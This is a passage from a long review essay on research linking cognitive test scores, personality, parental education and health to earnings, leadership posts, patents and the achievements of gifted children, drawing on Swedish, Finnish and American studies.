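The Finnish results are close to the straight-line prediction, so the steepening by itself does not mean that cognitive ability becomes more important at the top. They differ from the prediction more clearly at the bottom, where average scores barely change with earnings. Scores also vary less among top earners, whereas a simple straight-line relation would have the same spread at every level. This narrower spread is better evidence that low scores become a greater obstacle near the top, although a test too easy to separate the best scorers could also cause it.

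### Why the countries might differ

The Swedish and Finnish curves look very similar below the best-paid tenth. Whatever causes the gap must therefore affect top earners much more than everyone else. Terviö tested several possible causes in the Finnish data.

The nine-point scale was one possible explanation, because it does not separate the best scorers. The Finnish military also left the boundaries between scores unchanged for years while test results improved. The average had reached 5.87 by the mid-1990s and fell to 5.17 when the military reset the scale. But when Terviö compared the nine-point scores with his more precise ones, he found almost the same curve. Norway's military also uses a nine-point scale, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*, yet Norwegian scores keep rising with earnings even among top earners.

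The Swedish study also defined income more narrowly, counting wages, while Terviö added income from running a business. Leaving out business income made little difference to his results, but he could not rule out that the two countries separate earnings from investment income differently. That would matter most for wealthy owners who can choose how to pay themselves.

Terviö could not fully check the effect of top-coding, which hides the highest incomes. In the Finnish data, every wage in a year's top 1 per cent was replaced with the median for that group. This affected almost 90 per cent of the yearly wages of the highest-earning men. Terviö expected top-coding to flatten the curve near the top, so it would not explain why Finland's was steeper. But it could also have the opposite effect, because a man then needs many years of high pay, not one enormous bonus, to reach the top group. If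 steady high earners are more able than men who had one exceptional year, top-coding would raise the group's average score. Uncensored Finnish data exist, but Terviö did not have them for the note.

Men who moved abroad could distort either country's curve. Some Finns who worked abroad without changing their official residence appear in the data to have earned almost nothing. Terviö's educated guess was that this explained why the very lowest earners had slightly higher scores than those just above them. Emigration could also flatten the top of the Swedish curve if Sweden lost more of its most able high earners than Finland did, but Terviö did not test this.

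The two countries also tested different groups of men. Sweden tested men before service and covered about 94 per cent of those born in the country. Finland tested conscripts in their first weeks of service, so its data include only 80 per cent. But coverage was about 85 per cent throughout the upper half of earners, and Terviö thought the missing men would need implausibly unusual scores to explain the gap. The gap could also arise if future top earners in Sweden often took the test carelessly, which would make their scores noisier, but Terviö had no direct evidence that they did.

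Sample selection seems a likelier explanation for the difference than age. The Swedish study excluded men who had joined the labour market before 1991, even if they were the right age, while Terviö selected men by year of birth. He mentioned the difference in birth years but did not repeat his analysis with the Swedish entry rule. persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, suggested that the Swedish study had captured men too early in their careers, but the study's main analysis covered the same ages as Terviö's. persistentruminator also pointed to separate Swedish curves for men 2, 10 and 20 years into their careers, and read the 20-year curve as still rising above the 90th percentile of earnings, though more slowly. That would make the plateau less clear-cut.

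The labour markets may really differ. Terviö could not think of a mechanism that would explain a difference between two such similar countries, and the Norwegian result makes Sweden look like the exception. Keuschnigg speculated that the plateau might be even stronger in the United States or Singapore, where incomes are more unequal, but the Nordic data cannot test this.

### Whether extra ability stops paying off

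Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of men at each level of pay. That average could level off among top earners even if the ablest men still had the best chance of reaching the top, so a plateau would not mean that higher scores stop helping above some level. Terviö instead grouped men by test score and found that their average position in the earnings ranking rose almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of scores, and slightly faster after that.

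Two Swedish studies cited in *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* also found a fairly steady relation between ability and pay. In one, pay rose fastest with ability among men with the lowest scores and at similar rates among everyone else. Lindqvist and Vestman's fitted curve instead steepened towards the top, but in both cases pay still rose with ability among high scorers.

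In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used long-running British and American surveys to look for a score above which more ability stops being useful. They found none. Most links between ability and later outcomes were either close to straight lines or very weak. This finding applies to people in general and is weaker evidence about the very highest earners, who are rare in surveys.

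Income also differs from wealth, which may give a person more lasting influence. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* gives one reason to expect ability to matter more for wealth than for income. People with higher scores tend to be more patient and more willing to take risks, and returns on their savings and investments compound over time. Jay Zagorsky's *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007) found little support for this in the American NLSY79 survey. Higher scorers earned more, but scores had no clear relation to wealth after he controlled for other differences between people.

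## Chief executives and politicians

Heads of companies and town councils have a lot of influence over other people, which not all high earners do, and they usually hold their posts because other people chose them. Economists have used the Swedish enlistment scores to find out who gets these posts, and psychologists have studied how people judge the leaders they work with.

### The scores of Swedish chief executives

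*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the scores of about 1.3 million men to company records for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of them ran a company with at least five employees during those years. The table groups these 26,000 by the total assets of the largest firm they ran, in Swedish kronor (one krona was worth about 13 US cents). Both scores use the military's nine-point scale.

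| Group | Men | Cognitive test | Interview rating | Height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,268,176 | 5.15 | 5.09 | 179.1 |
| Chief executives, under 100 million | 21,937 | 6.02 | 6.14 | 180.3 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 6.60 | 6.67 | 181.4 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 672 | 6.84 | 6.93 | 181.6 |
| Over 10 billion | 148 | 7.16 | 7.36 | 183.5 |
| Physicians | 9,384 | 7.49 | 6.37 | 181.0 |
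| Engineers | 39,567 | 7.11 | 5.89 | 180.5 |
| Lawyers | 6,192 | 6.66 | 6.13 | 180.7 |

All three traits rise with firm size. Chief executives of the largest firms did about as well on the cognitive test as engineers and slightly worse than physicians, but psychologists rated them a point higher than physicians in the interview.

The median large-firm chief executive outscored 83 per cent of all men on the cognitive test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He outscored 92 per cent in the interview and was taller than 74 per cent. Adams and colleagues combined the traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. The interview rating received 58 per cent of the weight, the cognitive test 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. The median large-firm chief executive was in the top 5 per cent on the combined score.

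Adams and colleagues suggest that the traits are necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" is too strong for cognitive ability alone, since about one in 20 large-firm chief executives had scored below the average man on the test. It fits the combined score better, because 95 per cent of these chief executives were in the top third on that score.

### Why most high scorers never run a large firm

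More than 60,000 men had a higher combined score than the median large-firm chief executive, but only about 74 of them ran a large firm. Their chance of doing so was therefore small, about 1 in 800, though still twenty times the chance for everyone else, which was about 1 in 16,000.

The main reason is that the data included only 148 such men. However, if boards had chosen purely by the combined score, all 148 would have come from the top 0.01 per cent of men, but half actually came from outside the top 5 per cent.

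Some able men did not want to run a large firm. Many of the men who beat the median large-firm chief executive and had a recorded occupation worked in engineering, teaching or medicine. But a third of the men in this group, about 18,000, were managers in companies, and 3,610 of these managers already ran a smaller firm. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many managers would have turned down the top job at a large firm. They suggest that relevant experience, early connections and luck, such as getting a valuable internship, may explain who got the job, but they did not measure any of these.

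The bell-curve calculation for top earners also gives a rough correlation for chief executives. If the men who run large firms are the most successful 1 in 8,600 in business, they average 3.9 SD above the mean for success. They averaged 1.04 SD above the mean on the cognitive test, which implies a correlation of about 0.27 between cognitive ability and success. The same method gives about 0.43 for the combined score. Both values are ordinary for studies of traits and careers, so the data do not suggest that cognitive ability becomes decisive or irrelevant at the top of business.

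Trait scores therefore predict what a group of leaders will be like much better than they identify future leaders. They are also a poor guide to how much power is available. If every Swedish man's score rose by one SD, the country might become richer, but each firm would still have only one chief executive.

### Candidates, mayors and members of parliament

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers everyone who ran for a Swedish municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, more than 200,000 people. It has enlistment scores for men born between 1951 and 1980. The leadership score in the table comes from an interview about a man's suitability for military command.

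| Group | Cognitive test | The same as an IQ | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Council candidates who lost | 5.6 | 104 | 5.6 |
| Elected councillors | 6.0 | 107 | 5.9 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 110 | 6.5 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 113 | 6.8 |

Mayors in Sweden are powerful because municipalities run schools, child care and elder care, and spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. Cognitive and leadership scores both rise at every step up to mayor, and again for members of parliament. Leadership scores rise most between councillors and mayors. Dal Bó and colleagues report that the military gave leadership scores only to men who got at least 5 on the cognitive test, so the comparison leaves out many men who would probably have received low leadership scores. It may therefore understate how far politicians differ from other men.

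Swedish politicians earned more than average before taking office, although some economic models predict that able people will avoid politics because they have better-paid careers to give up. Most councillors work part-time, and the municipality pays them only for time spent in meetings. Even in parties with almost no chance of filling a full-time post, politicians scored higher than other local people, which suggests that many of them wanted the work for its own sake. Money seems to matter too, since top local politicians scored higher where mayors' pay was higher relative to local earnings.

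Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own brothers to test whether these differences arose because rich families gave their sons both higher scores and a route into politics. Elected politicians' lead over their brothers was 70 per cent as large as their lead over the population on the cognitive test, and 78 per cent as large on the leadership score. The brothers were therefore somewhat above average, but most of the difference arose within families. Councillors' fathers also had incomes very close to those of fathers in general, though members of parliament came from somewhat richer families.

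In 2011, doctors averaged 7.4 on the cognitive test and academic economists 7.0, compared with 6.2 for mayors. But the economists averaged 5.9 for leadership, half a point less than the mayors. Mayors' scores matched those of chief executives of companies with 25 to 249 employees, who earned about 50 per cent more. People choose their careers, so these averages do not show that an economist who wanted to be mayor would have failed.

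For women, Dal Bó and colleagues instead used a measure of earning power that compares people's incomes with those of others of similar age, education and employment. On that measure, female politicians outscored other women by at least as much as male politicians outscored other men.

### Intelligence and personality in studies of leadership

The Swedish studies measure who holds a post. Psychologists have more often studied whether people with higher test scores become leaders within a group, or whether others rate them as good leaders. Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled 151 samples in *Intelligence and leadership* (2004) and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, which rose to 0.27 (about 7 per cent of the variance) after they corrected for range restriction.

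The correlation between intelligence and leadership was stronger when researchers measured how intelligent a person seemed to others than when they used a written test. People may be responding to signs of intelligence that tests miss, such as quick answers in a meeting. They may also assume that anyone who leads must be clever.

Judge and other colleagues reviewed the research on personality and leadership in 2002. *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), the University of Florida's account of his later study, ranks personality above intelligence. Judge argues there that politicians in a democracy need to present a compelling vision to win public support for their programmes. He describes Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan as very different leaders who were both charismatic, partly because both were extraverts.

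### Whether a leader can seem too clever

A weak average correlation could hide a stronger relation that changes direction. The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed in 1985 that people follow a leader who is cleverer than they are, but not one who is so much cleverer that they can't understand the leader's ideas. In his model, group members up to one SD below the leader can follow the argument, while members who are cleverer than the leader may challenge it. Let x be the leader's distance above the group's average in SDs, and let Φ(x) be the share of the group who score below x. The leader's potential influence is then:

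influence = [Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1)] − [1 − Φ(x)]

The first bracket is the share of the group who can follow the leader, and the second is the share who may challenge the leader. For a leader of average intelligence for the group, these are 34 and 50 per cent, so critics outnumber followers. At 1.2 SD above average they are 31 and 12 per cent, and followers outnumber critics by the largest possible margin. At 2 SD they are 14 and 2 per cent, so the leader has almost no critics but less than half as many followers as an average leader.

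The best level of intelligence for a leader depends on the group, so a leader of highly intelligent people should be even more intelligent than they are. The model also assumes that very intelligent leaders do not simplify their message. Simonton reasoned that doing so would seem condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others.

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested this theory on 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. About eight people, including subordinates, colleagues and the manager's boss, rated each manager. The questionnaires covered behaviour such as inspiring people, setting strategy and helping others reach their targets. The researchers assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they predicted that ratings would peak at a manager's IQ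 of about 124.

For eight of the ten effective leadership styles, ratings rose with IQ and then fell. The average peak was at an IQ of about 120, which is not significantly different from the prediction. The data did not show that managers with very low or very high IQs were rated worst on ineffective styles, such as avoiding decisions, as the theory also implied.

The rise in ratings up to the peak is better supported than the fall after it. Only 171 managers took the 12-minute intelligence test. Their scores roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that fewer than 40 scored above the peak and only about 10 had an IQ of 130 or more. The fitted curve was also a parabola, which must turn down somewhere, even if the true relation only flattens.

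Intelligence also mattered less than other characteristics. Age, sex, personality and IQ together explained about 22 per cent of the variance in ratings. IQ added only about 4 percentage points of this, most of which depended on modelling its relationship with ratings as a curve.

The data on Swedish chief executives show no similar fall. Men who scored 7 on the cognitive test made up about 13 per cent of the population and 31 per cent of large-firm chief executives, or 2.4 times their share. Men who scored 9, equivalent to an IQ of about 126 or more, made up 4 per cent of the population and 17 per cent of these chief executives, more than four times their share. Among chief executives, pay also kept rising with cognitive scores, even when Adams and colleagues split the top group into four. Boards may judge candidates differently from the way subordinates judge their leaders, or the very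 able men who reached the top may also have had unusually good social skills.

Ratings also leave out the results of a leader's decisions. A manager could inspire people while choosing a bad strategy, or choose a good strategy that is unpopular. Antonakis, quoted by the University of Lausanne, where he works, expects high IQ to cause fewer problems in strategic roles, where people judge leaders mainly on whether they meet their targets. But the university's *The leadership IQ dilemma* raises the possibility that, if promotion depends partly on ratings from subordinates and colleagues, very intelligent people miss out on senior jobs they would do well.

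### Winning office and using it well

When other people decide who gets a post, traits that win their trust can matter more than traits that help the holder do the job. Antonakis and colleagues' clearest example comes from earlier research on American presidents, which found that more intellectually brilliant presidents tended to perform better in office, but that the most brilliant had won their elections by the narrowest margins. Antonakis and colleagues also quote a remark from 1969 that the crowd "prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". There have been too few presidents for the election finding to be strong evidence, and the margin of victory also depends on the opponent.

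The people who choose Swedish politicians often know them well. Swedes vote mainly for a party, which ranks its candidates on a list. Voters can also choose an individual candidate, but these votes have rarely changed who gets a seat. Local parties can watch members argue and propose policies for years before moving them up the list. Of the members of parliament elected in 2010, 72 per cent had previously won a council seat for the same party. Dal Bó and colleagues found that candidates at the top of the list had higher cognitive and leadership scores than those below them, and that the differences were larger where elections were close. A party that expects a close result has more to lose from a weak candidate. These results may not hold in countries where candidates appeal directly to voters, or where money and fame count for more.

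Some chief executives, such as founders and heirs of family firms, do not have to be chosen from a wide field. Founders of family firms averaged 5.77 on the cognitive test and heirs who ran them averaged 5.73, compared with 6.29 for chief executives of other companies. Founders and heirs also had lower interview ratings. Family firms are usually smaller, but Adams and colleagues found similar differences after allowing for size. Reaching the top without being selected by others makes ownership and family ties more important relative to the measured traits. It does not necessarily favour the incompetent, since founders and heirs still scored above the average man and founders had built a business that survived.

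Finding out which traits help people use power well is harder. Adams and colleagues studied about 1,700 chief executives who had changed firms, and looked for differences in investment, debt, acquisitions, cash, dividends and profitability that carried over from one firm to the next. They tested 18 links between these differences and the three traits. Three were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about one. Executives with higher cognitive scores tended to borrow more, buy more companies and earn slightly lower operating returns.

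Struggling firms may look for more intelligent chief executives, so the lower returns do not show that intelligence harms a business. Any benefit is also harder to detect because cognitive scores vary only 63 per cent as much among large-firm chief executives as among all men.

*Intelligence and leadership*, a meta-analysis by Judge, Colbert and Ilies, found that intelligence correlated about equally with other people's opinions of leaders and with objective measures of leadership. This is some evidence against a sharp division between winning approval and getting results. If followers systematically undervalued intelligence, we would expect intelligence to predict the objective measures better. However, these correlations are averages across many kinds of leader and could miss a bias against the few most intelligent leaders.

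## Gifted children, scientists and inventors

Chief executives and politicians usually need other people to choose them. Scientists and inventors depend less on approval because others can check a proof or test a device. The careers of scientists and inventors may give a clearer picture of what people with very high cognitive ability can achieve. Two American studies selected children with exceptional test scores and followed them for decades. Finnish records link men's military test scores to the patents they later obtained.

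### Terman's gifted children

In 1921 Lewis Terman, who had adapted Binet's test for American children, began searching California's schools for pupils with an IQ of about 140 or more. According to Marginal Revolution's *How does your personality correlate with your paycheck?* (2018), that score put them in the top 0.5 per cent at the time. The group had 856 boys and 672 girls, and the data on their lives run to 1991.

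Terman's 30-year results, released in the 1950s, showed that most of the children he studied had become healthy, well-adjusted and successful adults. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Fate of Child Prodigies* (2016) recounts how this contradicted what many people believed at the time, that child prodigies grew up to be sickly and obscure. Family background may also have helped the children.

Terman wanted every American schoolchild to take an IQ test, believed that the brightest should lead the country, and supported eugenics. Warne (2018) reports that a journal reviewer doubted whether anyone should still analyse Terman's data, because of the racist attitudes behind the study. Terman's views are a good reason to distrust his interpretations, but other researchers have since analysed the data themselves.

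The most and least successful men in Terman's group had similar IQs, according to Nautilus, a science magazine. Range restriction could explain this, because IQs above 140 on a bell curve have a standard deviation of only 4 or 5 points. A correlation of 0.3 between IQ and success in the population would fall to about 0.09 in the group.

### The future Nobel laureates Terman turned down

Terman tested and rejected two boys who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Luis Alvarez, who was about 10 when he took the test, won it in 1968 for his work on hydrogen bubble chambers, used to study elementary particles. William Shockley shared the 1956 prize. None of the children Terman selected won a Nobel, according to Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think*.

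*Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold* (Warne, Larsen and Clark, 2020) simulated Terman's selection of gifted children from 168,000 candidates. It found that he was unlikely to pick a future Nobel laureate, mainly because laureates are rare and his IQ cutoff was high. Changing his method enough to select one or both of the two boys he missed who later won the prize would have been impractical.

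Terman's 1,528 children made up 0.9 per cent of the candidates. Even if each of them had been 50 times as likely as any other candidate to win a Nobel, the chance that any particular laureate came from Terman's group would have been only 31 per cent. The chance that neither of two laureates came from the group would have been 47 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if IQ had no connection with winning. The absence of laureates is therefore weak evidence against even a very strong link between IQ and scientific success.

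The psychologist Arthur Jensen, quoted on the blog Information Processing (2012), put both boys' scores in the mid-130s. That is around the top 1 per cent, and close enough to the cutoff for luck to matter. If two sittings of the test correlate at 0.9, a child who scores 135 has about a one in ten chance of reaching 140 the second time. The two cases show that a childhood score of 140 is not necessary for a Nobel Prize, but they don't suggest that an average score is enough. Jensen thought few if any people with IQs below about 122 to 130 became known for important intellectual or artistic work.

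### Personality and lifetime earnings

In *Personality, IQ, and lifetime earnings*, Gensowski (2018) used Terman's data to study which personality traits went with higher earnings among people with very high IQs. Men who scored one SD higher on conscientiousness earned $567,000 more over their lives, or 16.7 per cent of average lifetime earnings, according to Marginal Revolution. Men who scored one SD higher on extraversion earned about $490,000 more. More agreeable men earned less.

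*Personality, IQ, and Lifetime Earnings* (Gensowski, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the effects on men's earnings developed fully only after age 30 and were largest between 40 and 60. A study that measured pay at 28 would therefore have missed most of them. Personality mattered most for highly educated men. *Miriam Gensowski publishes in Labour Economics* (University of Copenhagen, 2018) adds that conscientiousness raised earnings partly by leading people to get more education.

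Personality clearly still mattered in this high-IQ group. However, the results don't show that personality matters more than IQ, because Terman selected the children by IQ, and the resulting narrow range of IQ scores weakened mainly the link between IQ and earnings. The children were also at school in the early 1920s, and traits may affect earnings more or less today than they did during their working lives.

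### Testing 12-year-olds with a college entrance exam

Very able children are hard to compare on an ordinary school test because pupils in the top 1 per cent all get nearly everything right. In 1971 Julian Stanley, at Johns Hopkins University, started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which would use a much harder test. SMPY invited pupils who had scored in the top few percentage points on their schools' standardised tests to talent searches, where they took the SAT college entrance exam before they turned 13 (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). The study's five groups contain more than 6,000 people, and Stanley's successors planned to follow them for 50 years.

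The SAT separates children who would score about the same on a school test. According to *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski, 2016), IQs in the top 1 per cent run from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range. Few people are near the upper end, though. If IQ follows a bell curve, the top quarter of this group would average about 147 and the bottom quarter about 136, a gap of 11 points.

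*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1 per cent for 20 years. It compared the top and bottom quarters of this group on doctorates, income, patents and tenure (a permanent academic post) at one of the 50 highest-ranked American universities. In an earlier 10-year follow-up by Benbow, which the paper cites, the top quarter did significantly better than the bottom quarter on over 90 per cent of 37 educational measures, from standardised tests to competitive awards.

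Lubinski and Benbow (2021) conclude that extra ability matters even among the most able people. Some psychologists have argued that it stops mattering above a certain threshold, but Lubinski and Benbow attribute this apparent threshold to weak studies. They argue that to detect differences within the top 1 per cent, researchers need a test hard enough to separate the best scorers, a large sample, several outcomes that few people reach, and enough time for people to develop expertise.

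The bell-curve model from earlier sections shows why a large sample is needed. If ability and success have a correlation of 0.3, then among people in the top 1 per cent for ability, about 7.2 per cent of the top quarter would reach the top 1 per cent for success, compared with 4.6 per cent of the bottom quarter. The top quarter's chance is more than one and a half times as high, but in a study with 100 people in each quarter this would mean about 7 successes against 5, which could easily be chance. An ordinary correlation is therefore enough to explain both a visible advantage within the top 1 per cent and why small studies miss it.

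### What the children achieved

The longest follow-up covers two SMPY groups about four decades after they took the SAT. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science whose author was one of the children, quotes the main results. At the follow-up, 4.1 per cent of participants had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4 per cent were lawyers at major firms or organisations. Together, the participants had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles, and obtained 681 patents and $358 million in grants. These totals are impressive but hard to interpret, because a few prolific people may account for much of them.

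Researchers have also checked whether children with even higher scores do better still. In the 1980s and 1990s, Duke University's Talent Identification Program found 259 young people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age. The cutoff was about 700 on the mathematics part of the SAT or 630 on the verbal part before age 13 (Medical Xpress, 2016). *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) reports that 37 per cent of them had doctorates, 9 per cent held patents and 7.5 per cent had academic tenure by age 40.

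About 2 per cent of Americans have a doctorate, so the Duke group's rate was roughly twenty times as high. In the bell-curve model, a correlation of about 0.45 between ability and getting a doctorate would produce that rate. Zisman and Ganzach's surveys of ordinary adults imply a similar correlation, 0.48, between intelligence and education. The model may not hold so far from the average, but the result gives no sign that ability suddenly becomes more or less useful there.

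The Duke group's record in academic jobs is less impressive. Its members had higher average scores than the SMPY groups, but almost the same share had tenure at a research-intensive university (4.3 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent). The Duke group was about ten years younger at follow-up, and academic posts may have been harder to get, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people with rarer scores will always achieve proportionally more.

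### The mix of abilities and interests

A total score can also fail to show what kind of work suits someone. Park (2007) compared SMPY participants' verbal and mathematical scores with their later patents and literary work, such as novels and short stories. Counting only patents would have missed the success of the writers. Makel reports that in both SMPY and the Duke group, the balance between the two abilities helped predict the field in which a person would succeed.

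Mathematical ability only partly predicts who becomes a scientist. In *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, Lubinski and Benbow (2006) also emphasise spatial ability (skill at picturing and rotating shapes) and an interest in investigating things. Lubinski reports that Terman, late in his career, also came to think that interests and special aptitudes mattered.

The importance of interests is clearer when people had a choice of careers. Lubinski (2006) compared people SMPY had found in its talent searches with former graduate students. More of the former graduate students held academic posts, as expected, since they had already chosen further study. The share of gifted children who become professors therefore understates how many could have become professors.

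### Finnish inventors

Studies that begin with gifted children have no ordinary children to compare them with. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using records for 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981. It counts people as inventors if they had obtained a patent through the European Patent Office by 2013. About 1.2 per cent of the men and 0.15 per cent of the women had done so.

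For men born from 1961 onwards, the researchers also had military test scores. They used the visuospatial part, which tested abstract patterns, because they thought schooling affected it less than the verbal and arithmetic parts. Men at the top of the scale were five to six times as likely to be inventors as men in the middle. Terviö reads their graph as showing that about 7 per cent of men with the highest score were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median. Aghion and colleagues report that the share of inventors rose even more steeply at the top when they used the whole test.

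Because few people ever obtain a patent, these ratios are large even if the underlying correlation is modest. If visuospatial ability and success at inventing have a correlation of 0.3, then under the bell-curve model 6.4 per cent of the top 1 per cent of scorers become inventors, compared with 0.9 per cent of men with an average score. Both figures are close to the Finnish ones. A correlation of 0.3 is also typical of studies of pay.

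The same data can make high scorers seem much less important. If 7 per cent of men in the top percentile obtain a patent, compared with 1.2 per cent of all men, the top percentile supplies only about 6 per cent of male inventors, so a country that gave research jobs only to its highest scorers would lose most of its inventors.

### Parents' income and education

Family background was also strongly linked to inventing. Finns whose parents had the highest incomes were about ten times as likely to invent as those whose parents had the lowest. This surprised Aghion and colleagues, because Finland has low income inequality and free universities.

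Controlling for parents' education removed most of the link between parents' income and becoming an inventor. In the data, 6 per cent of people had a parent with a master's degree or higher, compared with 19 per cent of male inventors and 24 per cent of female inventors. Rich parents were more likely to be highly educated, so the link with income partly reflected their education.

Educated parents may simply have passed on their ability. To separate the effect of education from that of ability, the researchers used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. Finland opened several new universities during this period, which made it easier for some people to get a degree than for others of similar ability. If distance affected whether children became inventors only by changing whether their parents got a degree, the researchers can estimate the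 degree's effect by comparing families at different distances.

By this method, having a parent with a master's degree raised a person's chance of inventing by 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.7 per cent. The estimate applies only to families in which a parent studied because a university was nearby. A model designed to cover everyone gave a smaller average effect of 1.5 points.

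Places near universities differ in other ways too, so the researchers controlled for the incomes and education of people who grew up in the same municipality. They also repeated the analysis with the sons' own test scores:

| Increase in a son's chance of inventing if a parent has a master's degree | Without his test score | With his test score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 2.9 points | 2.3 points |
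| Using the mother's distance | 7.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Using the father's distance | 5.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Using both distances | 4.6 points | 2.9 points |

Parents' education therefore seems to matter among sons with the same score. The estimates are imprecise, and two of the three that use distance narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance after controlling for the test score. Parents may also pass on useful abilities that a pattern test does not measure. But controlling for the sons' scores may hide some of the benefit if parents' education raises those scores.

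Aghion and colleagues also studied whether a Finnish school reform gave children of less educated parents a better chance. In the 1970s, the reform raised the age at which schools separated pupils into academic and vocational tracks from 11 to 16. When the researchers used both parents' distances, the effect of having a highly educated parent fell from 4.5 points among people born in 1956–60 to 3.3 points among those born in 1966–70. They concluded that the reform had reduced the number of "lost Einsteins and Marie Curies". But the 1.2-point drop is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, and in the simple comparison the advantage of having an educated parent grew from 1.5 to 2.2 points. The drop was much larger when they used only the mother's distance, from 10 points to about 1, so the reform may well have helped, though by an uncertain amount.

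### Whether elite schools and admission tests explain the results

High scorers might succeed in science because their scores get them into better universities, rather than because they are better at research. American universities select students partly by the SAT, and a child who does well on it at 12 will probably do well at 17. A famous university can then provide laboratories, mentors and a name that impresses employers.

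Park (2008) tested part of this explanation by searching databases for the patents and scientific publications of 1,586 people from SMPY whose highest degrees were documented. Higher scorers did better on these measures than others with the same degree, which suggests that ability contributed to the research itself, beyond helping people get degrees. Two people with doctorates may still have had very different supervisors and equipment, so the comparison does not rule out that elite universities explain some of the advantage.

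SMPY might also have raised the achievements of the whole group by telling children they were exceptional and developing special teaching for them. This is a less convincing explanation for differences between the top and bottom quarters, since children in both quarters had qualified, unless the highest scorers received more encouragement.

The Finnish results are harder to explain by admission tests, because the military tested conscripts at about age 20 and patent offices do not ask inventors for their scores. Education probably still accounts for part of the link between scores and inventing. Ability may help people get more education, and an earlier Finnish study cited by Aghion and colleagues found that more education increased a person's chance of becoming an inventor.

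### Whether ability pays off more in science than in business

There are good reasons to expect cognitive test scores to predict success in research. Research consists largely of solving unfamiliar problems, which many cognitive tests also involve. Discoveries are also less scarce than top jobs, because a scientist can make one without taking anyone else's place. Colleagues who dislike a researcher can still use the results.

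The Finnish data allow a rough check, because they cover both patents and pay. Terviö found that among men in the top percentile of cognitive scores, 11 per cent of yearly wages between the ages of 35 and 45 were in the top 1 per cent for all wage earners. The usual share for men of that age must be above 1 per cent, because the comparison includes women and younger workers, who tend to earn less. If it is 2 per cent, the highest scorers were five to six times as likely as other men to have a top wage. They were about six times as likely as the average man to be inventors.

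On these figures, high scores were about as useful for reaching the top of the pay scale as for obtaining a patent. The comparison somewhat favors pay, because Terviö weighted his test scores to predict earnings, while the patent figure uses only the visuospatial part. A patent is also a low bar for scientific success. Many patents have little value, and one important discovery can matter more than hundreds of them, so ability may make more difference to the quality of research than to whether someone invents anything.

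## Health, fitness and height

Pay, promotions and patents mostly go to people who are well enough to work. A person's body affects which physical tasks they can do, whether they can keep up an effort for years, and how other people treat them. Economists can measure the effect of illness by comparing the same people before and after they fall ill. To study fitness and height, they mostly have to compare different people, who may also differ in upbringing and cognitive ability.

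### Earnings after a hospital admission

Dobkin, Finkelstein and colleagues (2018), in *The Economic Consequences of Hospital Admissions*, used a survey that interviews older Americans every two years. They followed people from 1992 to 2012 whose hospital admission was typically their first in at least three years. Everyone in the sample went into hospital at some point, so the study does not compare sick people with healthy people who may always have earned more. It compares earnings after an admission with the trend beforehand:

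earnings = survey-year effects + δr + μᵣ + error

Here r counts interviews before or after the admission, δ is the trend in earnings before the admission, and μᵣ is the departure from that trend after it. If earnings were already falling by $500 between interviews, only a fall beyond that counts as an effect of the admission. The table gives averages over the three years after admission, in 2005 dollars.

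| Age at admission | People | Yearly earnings before | Yearly loss | 95% range for the loss | Change in share working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 2,732 | $45,327 | $8,753 (19%) | $2,100 to $15,400 | −10 points, from 74% |
| 60–64 | 1,627 | $35,284 | $5,738 (16%) | −$400 to $11,900 | −12 points, from 55% |
| 65 and over | 5,785 | $8,248 | $868 (11%) | −$1,900 to $3,700 | +2 points, from 11% |

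The loss among people in their fifties is statistically significant, though its size is uncertain. The loss at ages 60 to 64 just misses statistical significance, and the two groups' losses do not differ significantly. Few people were still working after 65, so most had little pay to lose.

Among people in their fifties, the earnings lost to illness grew from $6,445 in the first year to $11,071 in the third. Most of those who left full-time work retired. If those who left had earned average pay, their departure would account for about 85 per cent of the first year's loss and 60 per cent of the third year's. Illness therefore reduced earnings largely by ending careers early.

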